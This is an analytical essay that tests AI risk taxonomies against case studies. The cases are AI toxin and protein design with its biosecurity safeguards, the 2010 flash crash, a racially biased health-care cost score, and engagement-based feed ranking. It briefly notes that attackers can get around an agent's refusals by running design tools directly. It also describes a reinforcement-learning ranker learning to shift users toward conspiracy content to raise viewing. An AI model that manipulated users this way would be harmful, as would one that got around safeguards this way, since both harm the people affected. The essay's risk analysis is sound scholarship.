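A chemical attack does most of its harm at once, and the amount of poison limits the damage. A pathogen makes copies of itself. If each infected person infected two others, then after n rounds of infection the number of new cases from a single first case would be:

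$$2^n$$

That gives about a million new cases in the 20th round and a billion in the 30th. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or avoid one another, but they can still spread very quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected one in four Americans and half of all Europeans within 100 days of scientists detecting and sequencing it.

This speed comes from the biology of the virus, not the intelligence of the software. The epidemic would spread just as fast if the attackers deleted the program the day after the search. A superintelligence on the decisive path, by contrast, has to keep gathering resources and defeating people's attempts to stop it. This kind of attack is an abrupt catastrophe from an ordinary system, a combination that Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses leave unnamed. It could also be the trigger at the end of an accumulative path,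 but only if other disruptions had already weakened society.

The danger grows gradually before an attack. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to the build-up of nuclear weapons, in which each addition slightly raises the chance of a catastrophic war. Similarly, each new design tool on a public website may add a little to what a malicious person could do. But her definition of the accumulative path refers to a build-up of disruptions, and a tool that nobody has misused has not disrupted anything.

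### Safeguards on design tools

Several groups have tried to measure this danger for biology. According to the *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, researchers at RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 of the most advanced tools and rated 13 "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (needing individual follow-up). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that 61.5 percent of the high-concern tools, or eight of the 13, were fully open source. It also cites a survey in which only 3 percent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Hanke and colleagues cite a larger survey of more than 1,100 models, in which fewer than 1.5 percent had any.

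The last two figures are less worrying than they may seem. Hanke and colleagues say that most biological models pose no substantial risk, so they may not need safeguards. The eight open tools in the high-concern group are more worrying, because a developer who has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can't recall them or see what people do with them.

Hanke and colleagues found no legally binding requirements or standard framework for reducing the misuse of biological models, in universities or companies. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes American governance as fragmented and slow, and notes that the rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA don't bind the whole private market. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues conclude in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) that researchers have done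 a lot to evaluate the risk but much less to work out practical steps against it.

Hanke and colleagues propose reviewing risky models before anyone builds them, for example when a scientist applies for funding. Reviewers would assess a model if it was likely to have a dangerous capability, such as predicting how a virus could become more transmissible, or if its developers planned to train it on sensitive pathogen data. They would weigh the risks against the benefits and recommend proportionate precautions. This is feasible because developers usually build a biological model for a particular purpose that they know from the start. The dangerous abilities of general-purpose AI tend to emerge unplanned, so narrow tools are easier to govern in this respect.

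The proposal would probably have missed the program at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, though, because that program designed chemicals, not proteins or viruses. Its purpose was to find medicines, and it predicted toxicity to protect patients. A review based on a tool's intended purpose can overlook a danger that appears only when somebody reverses that purpose, so reviewers would also have to consider what the tool would find if its scoring were changed. Chemical risks may need more attention in general, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says evaluators have concentrated on biological ones.

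Other safeguards apply later on the path from a design to a weapon. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes an August 2026 RAND report with nine measures, including managing access to dangerous information, making materials harder to get, detecting misuse and deterring attackers. The report treats preparation for outbreaks as a deterrent, presumably because an attack is less tempting if it is likely to fail. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. Guerra would give legitimate scientists tiered access to the most sensitive data, but much of biology's progress has come from open data, and tighter access could slow that progress.

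### When an agent runs the tool

Specialist design tools used to require experts to run them, which was a modest safeguard. General-purpose AI agents now do some of that work. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), two versions of the company's Claude model designed small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many medicines do. People selected 15 targets, wrote a long prompt and provided computing power. Claude then decided where on each target a protein should attach, ran several publicly available design programs, improved the candidates over many rounds and chose which to submit.

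Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 designs. About 27 percent of them (354) worked, compared with the 10 to 15 percent that Anthropic considers typical, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one working design. Identifying the designs that worked required laboratory tests.

In this project, people still chose the overall aim, but the agent chose the tools and many of the smaller aims. A malicious user with such an agent would need less expertise than one who had to run the design programs alone. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly better plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had access to a leading AI model. A better plan still falls short of a weapon, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little research on how much easier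 chat interfaces make specialist tools to use. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* adds that laboratories which run automated experiments for remote customers may give more people access to skills that used to be a barrier, although these laboratories still need people for oversight and implementation.

Because a general-purpose agent receives requests in words, its developer can also train it to refuse some of them or restrict who may make them, whereas a molecule generator maximizes whatever score it is given. When Anthropic published its results, it was blocking protein design for general users of its most capable model and planning an access programme for scientists. An attacker can avoid these controls by running the design tools directly or by using an agent that lacks them.

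The agent also changes the classification. An attack would still be malicious use, but the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues to make developers of general-purpose AI legally liable would apply to the company behind the agent, whereas it applies to nobody when an attacker uses a generator alone. An agent that began looking for poisons to pursue a goal of its own would be a rogue AI, which a generator by itself can't be. In the accountability taxonomy, the attack would involve more creators, because one company built the agent and several university groups may have built the tools it used. If none of them is primarily accountable for the combination, the answer to the tree's first question is no, and the attack counts as diffusion of responsibility even though a single group of terrorists planned all of it.

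## Trading algorithms in the 2010 flash crash

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained almost all of them in the next fifteen. Computer programs did much of the trading. Unlike the overnight search for toxic molecules, the flash crash did real damage. Researchers have detailed records of the trades but still disagree about what caused the crash, and their disagreement affects how each taxonomy classifies the harm.

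### From the sell order to the recovery

The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report on the crash later that year. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, quote the report's account at length and add their own study of E-mini transactions on May 6 and the three days before. The two accounts aren't independent, because the regulators drew partly on an early version of the paper. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, also examine, millisecond by millisecond, orders that never led to a trade.

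Bad economic news from Europe had made markets nervous all day, according to *Crash Cart* (2010), a statement by the CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton. By mid-afternoon, sellers were struggling to find buyers. The main events followed in this order (Eastern time):

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:45:28 | The broad market falls by 5 to 6 percent |
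| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy fewer than 1,050 E-minis remain, less than 1 percent of the number that morning. The exchange's software pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes after five seconds, and the E-mini's price steadies and then rises |
| 2:46 to 2:50 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fall from $39.98 to one cent and return to $39.51 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price, and most shares trade normally again |

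The mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, wanted to protect against a fall in the value of the shares it held. Its program was set to sell contracts at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program placed orders without human approval, but like Boeing's flight software, it followed a fixed rule and didn't plan, so it is a narrow optimizer only in a loose sense.

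On the three previous days, traders exchanged an average of about 2.4 million E-minis in the 405 minutes of each day that Kirilenko and colleagues studied, or roughly 5,900 a minute. At that pace, the 9 percent rule would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken well over two hours. On May 6, it sold about 35,000 in 13 minutes.

### The fastest traders

Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by how they behaved. They classed 16 as high-frequency traders, which bought and sold constantly but never held much for long. These accounts were responsible for about 34 percent of trading on the three days before the crash and 29 percent on the day itself. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts over the four days. A larger group of slower intermediaries never held more than 1,500, so neither group could absorb an order for 75,000.

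The high-frequency traders bought as prices began to fall, but shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price dropped further. Kirilenko and colleagues measured, second by second, how these traders' holdings moved with the price, and found the same relationship during the crash as on the three earlier days. Only the slower intermediaries' pattern changed. The fastest programs were apparently trading as usual rather than malfunctioning, in a market where their usual trading had become dangerous.

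In the slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Albert Kyle, who co-wrote the paper, describes how these traders sped up the sell program. They passed contracts among themselves like a hot potato, which raised the number of trades. The program set its pace by that number, so it sold faster even though the number of people who wanted to keep the contracts had not risen.

### How sensible rules can produce a crash

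A simple model shows how strong this loop can be. Suppose investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and three kinds of program then join the market:

- A seller's program sells 9 percent of the previous minute's volume, so that it never makes up much of the market.
- Fast traders' programs buy what it sells, but they avoid large holdings and quickly pass the contracts on. Each contract changes hands ten times in all.
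- Long-term buyers' programs take up to 1,000 of these contracts a minute. They stop buying once the price has fallen by 4 percent, because an unexplained fall may mean bad news.

If q is the number of contracts the seller sells in a minute and V is the total volume, then:

$$q_{t+1} = 0.09\,V_t, \qquad V_t = 10{,}000 + 10\,q_t$$

Suppose also that every 1,000 contracts without a long-term buyer push the price down by 1 percent of its starting value.

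| Minute | Seller sells | Total volume | Contracts without a long-term buyer | Total fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 19,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1,710 | 27,100 | 710 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 2,439 | 34,390 | 1,439 | 2.1% |
| 4 | 3,095 | 40,951 | 2,095 | 4.2% |
| 5 | 3,686 | 46,856 | 3,686 | 7.9% |

Every program has followed a defensible rule, and none has an objective that involves lower prices. The crash happens because each contract changes hands ten times. If each changed hands only twice, the seller's sales would level off at just under 1,100 a minute, and the price would fall by less than 0.1 percent a minute. A one-minute pause in trading would also break the loop, because the seller's sales are set at 9 percent of trading volume, which would be zero.

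The real market was far more complicated than the model. No outsider can check the model against the actual programs because, as Aldrich and colleagues point out, researchers can't see how the trading algorithms worked or run the day again.

### Three explanations of the crash

One explanation is that the mutual fund's order was the main cause. Aldrich and colleagues find that the data fit the regulators' account, in which a large and badly executed sale hit a nervous market. In their simulation, such a sale produces a crash without any news about companies or the economy. This shows that the sale could have been enough to cause the crash, though they accept that other explanations remain possible.

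The size of the order can't fully explain the crash. An early report by the regulators, described in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, mentions a firm that only sold E-minis between 2:32 and 2:51. If this was the mutual fund, as the starting time suggests, its program kept selling under the same rule for more than five minutes after prices had begun to recover.

A second explanation is that interactions among many firms' programs and several markets caused the crash. Chilton said the markets "went into shock" when the fund sold, but concluded that "there was no one culprit". Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compares modern markets to a nuclear power plant because both have parts that interact in complex ways and affect one another quickly. Aldrich and colleagues also allow that the market may have been so close to a tipping point that any of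 millions of actions could have set off the fall.

The third explanation concerns Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from London. In April 2015, the CFTC (2015) accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply and demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. He had modified an ordinary trading platform to place four to six very large sell orders at a time. The program moved the orders whenever the price moved, keeping them close enough to the current price for other traders to see but too far from it to trade.

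Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in a related civil case he admitted to manipulating prices on May 6. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that his program ran for more than four hours that day and changed its orders over 81,000 times, but traded only 81 contracts. At their peak, the orders made up 20 to 29 percent of all offers to sell E-minis. The court found that they contributed to an extreme imbalance between offers to sell and offers to buy.

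That finding is weaker than a finding that he caused the crash. Sarao knew what orders he had placed, but he couldn't know how thousands of other accounts had reacted to them. He also cancelled the program's orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, so they could have contributed only through effects that continued after he cancelled them.

Aldrich and colleagues tested whether large orders far from the current price affect what the price does next. They found almost no relationship, and any they did find was tiny. They consider it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash, although they can't rule out that some firms' programs reacted to distant orders. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* adds that Sarao placed such orders on many other days without a crash. This argument is less convincing, because orders that are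 usually harmless can still do damage when buyers are scarce.

It was still unclear whether Sarao's trades had contributed to the crash when a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in January 2020. The Los Angeles Times wrote only that they "may have contributed" (*Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

### One crash, several types

*TASRA* classifies the crash as Type 1, diffusion of responsibility, which is right if the second explanation is correct. If the mutual fund's program was mainly responsible, the crash would be Type 2, "bigger than expected", because the program had an identifiable creator who presumably didn't expect it to affect the whole country.

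Sarao's case looks like Type 5, criminal weaponization, since he modified software to deceive people. But in the decision tree, the question of intent comes after the question of whether the creators expected a major impact on society. Sarao probably expected to move the price of one contract slightly and briefly. Aldrich and colleagues argue that even if his orders were necessary for the crash, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. On a strict reading, then, Sarao's failure to anticipate the damage puts his case in Type 2, along with that of the careless mutual fund.

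The tree isn't enough to classify the crash. Its first question is who created "the technology", and someone has to decide whether that means the fund's program, Sarao's program or all the programs in the market, which already means choosing an explanation of the crash.

The cause of the crash matters more for assigning blame than for preventing another. Even without knowing whether a fund, a criminal or nobody in particular started the selling, a regulator could prosecute spoofers, pause trading when buyers disappear, and require programs that execute large orders to take account of the price.

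### Flash war

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside discuss the 2010 flash crash in a category about competition, under the military AI race. They use it as an analogy for a "flash war", in which automated systems on opposing sides react to each other so quickly that a small incident becomes a war before people can intervene.

Competition helps to explain why trading is so fast, but it explains the speed better than the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders often bought the last contracts available at a given price just before the price rose. This fits theories in which a slightly faster program profits at a slower one's expense, an advantage that gives every firm a reason to be quicker than its rivals. But the firms had the same reason on May 3, 4 and 5, when there was no crash. The model above would produce the same fall if one company owned all the programs, since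 none of its rules involves a competitor.

The connections between systems, often called coupling, are a better explanation. Arbitrageurs are traders who buy in a market where the price is low and sell in another where it is higher. On May 6, they bought E-minis and sold shares, which spread the selling from futures to the stock market but also let the fund reach buyers in other markets. Menkveld (2017) explains that when arbitrage weakens, a large seller can reach only the buyers in its own market.

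*The Flash Crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) provides suggestive evidence that a breakdown in the links between markets made the crash possible. Yueshen told the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge that prices in different markets had stopped matching just before the crash, and that the first shares to show the problem were the first to crash. An earlier study, summarized in the CFA Institute's *Exchange Traded Funds Market Structure and the Flash Crash*, also found that the division of trading among many venues helped explain the extreme price movements. Simply loosening the connections between markets could therefore make a crash worse.

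The same distinction matters for flash war. Depending on the case, it might help to slow down automated responses or to strengthen a connection, such as a direct line between two governments. Treating the problem only as a race would draw attention to how fast each side is arming and away from how their systems would respond to each other.

War also lacks two things that helped the market recover. A low price attracts buyers, but an attack gives the other side no comparable reason to de-escalate. The exchange could also pause E-mini trading for everyone at once, and opposing armies have no equivalent that could pause them both. The crash is good evidence that automated systems can interact too quickly for people to follow, but weak evidence of how often military systems would do so.

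*TASRA* says that people were able to intervene afterwards and reverse the damage. But the exchange's pause was automatic, so the useful human decision was to install it beforehand. The pause's effect is also uncertain. Aldrich and colleagues found that price reports for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 arrived increasingly late during the fall. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled as late, and prices immediately began to recover. Traders may have stopped buying because they couldn't trust the reports, and returned when they understood the problem. Or the delays may have been only a symptom of frantic trading. Aldrich and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

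### Risks from interacting systems

Researchers have since looked for similar patterns outside finance. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, reviewed existing examples and developed two detailed scenarios, one about an electricity grid and the other about social welfare. In the grid scenario, AI agents that trade electricity may copy one another's behaviour and make prices swing sharply. Prices may also move chaotically when different kinds of agents interact.

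Their definition of an agent is unusually broad. It includes a program that only controls a heating system's temperature, so their analysis can cover the mutual fund's sell program without attributing ambitions to it. They call behaviour "emergent" if it arises from the interaction of a system's parts and nobody can deduce it from one part alone. They also warn that good behaviour by each part doesn't guarantee a good result for the whole, which is the problem in the model with the three programs. This approach fits the second explanation of the crash better than any of the four sources in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, though organizational risks come close because of their emphasis on complex systems.

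Darius and colleagues identified these risks by constructing scenarios, so engineers can use their study to learn what to look for but not to estimate how likely each risk is. Estimating those probabilities would require a test on a real or simulated grid.

### A crash that reversed itself

Kasirzadeh's four steps (a disturbance, spreading, compounding and an abrupt change) all fit into the 13 minutes between the start of the fund's program and the pause. But the crash followed neither of her paths to catastrophe, because no superintelligence caused it and society was in no danger of permanent collapse. Aldrich and colleagues note that someone who compared only the opening and closing prices would not know that anything unusual had happened.

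The recovery in prices didn't undo every loss. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40, many of them for ordinary customers. Some customers had left instructions to sell if a share fell below a certain price, and the crash triggered those sales when prices were very low. Exchanges cancelled some trades, but anyone whose sale at the bottom was not cancelled gained nothing from the rebound. Menkveld and Yueshen found that such an event can also be extremely expensive for the large seller.

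For the accumulative path, the important question is whether each crash leaves the market less able to survive the next, and a quick recovery doesn't answer it. INSEAD Knowledge mentions further flash crashes in 2013 and 2019, so the danger hadn't disappeared, but repeated crashes alone don't show that markets are getting weaker. The 2012 study summarized by the CFA Institute predicted that new rules would reduce the risk but not remove it.

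In Aldrich and colleagues' simulation, the chance of another crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up the available offers to slower investors who trade on what they think shares are worth. A regulator could track this ratio. If it rose year after year, the market could be growing more fragile even if every crash still ended within the hour.

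## A health-care score that predicted cost instead of need

A scoring program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care did harm that, unlike the flash crash, no single patient or doctor could have noticed. The hospitals run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so software ranks the candidates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

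### What the study measured

The study covered insured primary care patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 described themselves as Black and 43,539 as white. Commercial software gave each patient a yearly risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims data, which included age, diagnoses, medications and bills. The software did not use race. Patients at or above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the care programme. For those above the 55th, the hospital asked the patient's doctor to consider enrolling them.

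At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Test results also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, higher blood pressure and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score.

Black patients made up 17.7 percent of the group that qualified automatically. To estimate what the share should have been, Obermeyer and colleagues repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient just above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. In this simulation, the share rose to 46.5 percent.

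That figure needs some caution, because the simulation relied on how ill patients turned out to be, which a hospital can't know in advance. The researchers also trained three models of their own, which differed only in what they predicted. These give a better idea of what a hospital could achieve:

| What the model predicts | Black patients in the top 3 percent | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
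|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The study measured who would get a place in the program, but not how much the program would improve their health. It relied on the hospitals' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most.

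### Two patients with the same illnesses

The program estimated how much a patient would cost in the coming year, given the patient's record. If C is next year's cost and x is the record, the score is:

$$s(x) = E[C \mid X = x]$$

The score predicted cost well for both Black and white patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5 percent, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, although they had more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons for the lower spending, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' prejudices.

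Suppose Ruth and Denise each have four chronic conditions of equal severity. Ruth lives near a clinic and keeps every appointment, so her insurer pays $2,000 a year per condition. Denise works two jobs and often can't get to a doctor, so her insurer pays $1,600 per condition. The hospital offers a place to anyone expected to cost at least $8,000 a year.

| Patient | Conditions | Expected cost | Place? |
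|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 4 | $8,000 | Yes |
| Denise | 4 | $6,400 | No |
| Denise, after another diagnosis | 5 | $8,000 | Yes |

All three predictions may be exactly right, but Denise still has to develop a fifth illness to get the score Ruth got with four. This can happen even if the program has no data on race, because Denise's short list of claims lowers her score. If the score counted conditions instead, the two women would have started with equal scores.

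Once the model has been trained on past bills, the same record always produces the same score. It doesn't search for loopholes or act to change anyone's bills. The error is in the target, which people chose. KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* quotes Obermeyer as saying, "We should be blaming ourselves." The choice wasn't foolish, since care programmes are partly meant to save money and insurers already have accurate records of costs. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it also judged them by how well they predicted cost, so its test could not reveal this flaw.

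### What happened to the product

The study didn't name the program, but New York officials identified it as Impact Pro, made by Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. In October 2019 they wrote to UnitedHealth, telling it to show that the program was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. MLex (2019) published their objection to "relying on historic spending", which they said favoured white patients because those patients had had better access to care.

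Optum replied that the researchers had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to NBC News' *Racial bias found in widely used health care algorithm*. This was accurate, but it didn't answer the criticism of using cost as the target. Optum also told WIRED that doctors should never substitute such scores for their own knowledge of a patient.

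In the study, doctors' judgement corrected only a small part of the error. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, and picking those with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have made it 26.9 percent.

Before publication, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients nationwide. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with equal scores, so the original result is unlikely to have been peculiar to one hospital. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and kept the same kinds of input. The excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions. This was a test result, and the researchers described putting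 the improvements into a future version only as a goal.

### Other scores with the wrong target

The problem extends beyond one company. A 2020 investigation by STAT, a health news website, found it in several algorithms at hospitals across the country, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's summary (2020). *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes a guide in which Obermeyer and colleagues say that algorithms with the wrong target are "far more common" than algorithms that have the right target but predict it poorly for some groups.

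More data doesn't necessarily help. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) returned to the care-management case, training simple and complex models to predict future costs and checking how well each identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. It concludes that leaving out some predictors can make a score both more accurate and fairer when only a proxy is available as the target. The extra information probably helps a model predict the part of cost that depends on things other than illness, such as how easily a patient can reach a clinic.

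Replacing cost with diagnoses is only a partial solution, because a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) examined a model that predicts whether a doctor has diagnosed diabetes. Its scores underestimated the risk of having the disease for every group, especially Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The same problem could affect the corrected care-management score, because Black patients in the hospital's data had more illnesses than white patients but fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year compared with 4.94).

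Good medical care can even make a target the wrong one to predict. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) discusses a model that learned from hospital records that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. The records of who died were correct, but doctors deciding whom to treat first need to know who would die if everyone received the same care, and no hospital has a record of that.

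### Rogue AI or organizational failure

Hendrycks and colleagues use the care-management score as an example of proxy gaming. They describe past costs as a factor the program used to assess risk, but the study attributed the problem to what the program was built to predict, future costs. If someone tried to fix the program by removing past costs from its inputs, it would still predict future costs, and Denise would probably still rank below Ruth.

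A forecast doesn't exploit a loophole, so "gaming" is also the wrong word for it. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients with the same needs, so cost was already a poor measure of need before any software used it. The program only ranks patients, so it isn't a rogue AI by the paper's definition.

The case lends some support to their wider argument that more capable systems will do more damage with a flawed proxy. The finding about extra predictors is a modest example, because a model that is better at predicting cost can be worse at finding sick people. But that is a reason to check the target before improving the model, and the problem can arise in a model that has no goals.

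The category of organizational risks fits better, though not perfectly, because its definition refers to accidents and nothing malfunctioned here. But the same part of the paper discusses asbestos, lead in petrol and thalidomide, which people used widely before discovering the harm. The score resembles these products more than it resembles a reactor explosion. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that three groups may have lacked the knowledge to prevent the failure. Data scientists may not have realized how unequal access would affect a score based on cost, compliance staff may not have known how to test for it, and clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect a lack of treatment. An organization can fix all three gaps with training and audits.

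Releasing the product slowly, another of the paper's remedies, would have done little by itself, because the harm is visible only when someone compares the health of people with equal scores. A hospital could use the score for ten years without making that comparison.

### How knowledge changes the type

In the accountability taxonomy, the score looks like Type 3, "worse than expected". One company made it, presumably expected a program for managing the care of millions of people to have a major impact, and gave no sign of expecting harm. Once the company confirmed the researchers' results, it knew about the harm. If it then kept selling the same score, the harm became Type 4, willful indifference, even though the formula and the patients it passed over had not changed.

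| Who knows, and what they do | Type under the decision tree |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows | 3 |
| The vendor knows, and sells the old score while it works on a new one | 4 |
| The vendor knows, and drops the repair because sales are good | 4 |
| A hospital knows and carries on, but the vendor doesn't know | 3 |

The two middle rows describe conduct that deserves different amounts of blame, but they get the same type because the tree in *TASRA* classifies harms by what creators expect and intend, not by how quickly they act. The tree handles the last row less well because it has no question about hospitals, even though a hospital that reads the study and keeps using the score is indifferent in the ordinary sense.

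A vendor that never looks for such a problem also stays in Type 3, even though the spending gap was in the medical literature. A regulator could remove the advantage of not looking by requiring vendors to compare how ill patients from different groups are when their scores are equal. This check need not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports a method that identified the least biased of three targets using 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the available data.

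The analysis so far treats Impact Pro as the technology, but non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies have built similar scores. If the technology is cost-based scoring in general, it has no unified creator and the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility. The sensible response would then be a new industry-wide standard, because one company fixing its own score would leave the others unchanged.

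### Does it have to threaten civilization?

Kasirzadeh cites the study as an example of discrimination, one of the social risks that might start the accumulative path. The score would fit that path only if it made society less able to survive a shock. It might do so by damaging trust. Many Black patients already have less trust in the health system, and if news of biased scores reduced it further, fewer people might follow medical advice in a pandemic.

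This is plausible, but the study provides no evidence for it. Until someone finds some, the score is only a candidate case for the accumulative hypothesis. If a conceivable link to collapse were enough, almost any injustice would qualify, and the hypothesis would no longer help anyone decide which harms to monitor for existential risk.

A scheme for classifying catastrophic risks can reasonably leave out a harm like this one. That largely answers the criticism of Kasirzadeh, whose paper is explicitly about existential risk. It helps Hendrycks and colleagues less, because they chose the score to illustrate how AI might go rogue. An example can be smaller than the danger it illustrates, but it should work in the same way, and a fixed forecast of medical bills doesn't work like an AI going rogue.

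Critch and Russell can't use this defence, because their taxonomy also covers widespread harm to individuals and groups. They also call racism and other injustices risk factors for civilization, but a harm doesn't have to threaten civilization to be included in their taxonomy.

One hospital's bad ranking is not widespread enough to count as a societal harm. By industry estimates, however, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year, well over half the population. Most of them are far from the cut-off and lose nothing. Some gain, because somebody else gets the place that Denise doesn't. But if nearly every hospital ranks patients by expected cost, Denise can't escape the problem by changing hospitals. It is reasonable to call such a harm societal when so many institutions share the same wrong target that the people it disadvantages have nowhere else to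 go.

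## Feed-ranking systems that optimize for engagement

Social media platforms also rank by a proxy, engagement, which covers any action the platform can record a person taking on a post, such as clicking, replying or watching. A hospital's program scores each patient once a year, but a platform ranks posts again whenever somebody opens the app, and how people respond to one ranking becomes data for the next. Researchers disagree about how much ranking by engagement harms societies. In 2026, an American jury held two platforms responsible for harm to one young user.

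### From predictions to a feed

A ranking program starts with a set of posts that it could show. For each post, it predicts how likely the user is to react in various ways. It then multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and puts the highest totals at the top:

$$s(x) = w_c\,p_c(x) + w_r\,p_r(x) + w_m\,m(x)$$

Here p_c is the chance that the user clicks on post x, p_r is the chance of a reply, m is the expected viewing time in minutes, and each w is a weight. Real systems use more terms. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

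Suppose a platform has three posts for a user called Maya. It starts with weights of 10 for a click, 10 for a reply and 1 for a minute of viewing.

| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of a reply | Expected minutes | Score, original weights | Score, reply weight 30 | Score, minute weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's wedding photo | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.2 | **3.6** | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| An insult aimed at a politician | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 3.0 | **6.0** | 4.5 |
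| A cooking video | 0.12 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | **7.3** |

The wedding photo ranks first under the original weights. If the platform triples the weight on replies, the insult ranks first, and if it quadruples the weight on viewing time instead, the video does. The predictions about Maya are the same in all three cases, and all of them may be accurate. So the employees who choose the weights decide what she sees first, even if none of them ever reads the insult.

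### Rankers that change their users

The feed may also change Maya. Suppose gardening clips hold her attention for five minutes a day. A series about a supposed conspiracy holds it for only three minutes at first, but each episode makes her a little more suspicious and adds three minutes to the next day's viewing.

| Day | Minutes if she gets gardening clips | Minutes if she gets the conspiracy series |
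|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 20 | 30 |

A ranker that scores each item once, by the minutes it will bring today, picks the gardening clips. A ranker trained by reinforcement learning, a method that uses trial and error to increase a total reward over time, could learn to start with the conspiracy series. Its objective looks like this:

$$\max\; E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(x_t, u_t)\right], \qquad u_{t+1} = f(u_t, x_t)$$

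On day t, u_t is the user's state of mind, x_t is the post the ranker shows, and r is the number of minutes the user watches. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so later days count a little less. The equation on the right matters most because it makes the user's state of mind tomorrow depend on today's post, and training rewards the ranker for changing the user in ways that increase viewing.

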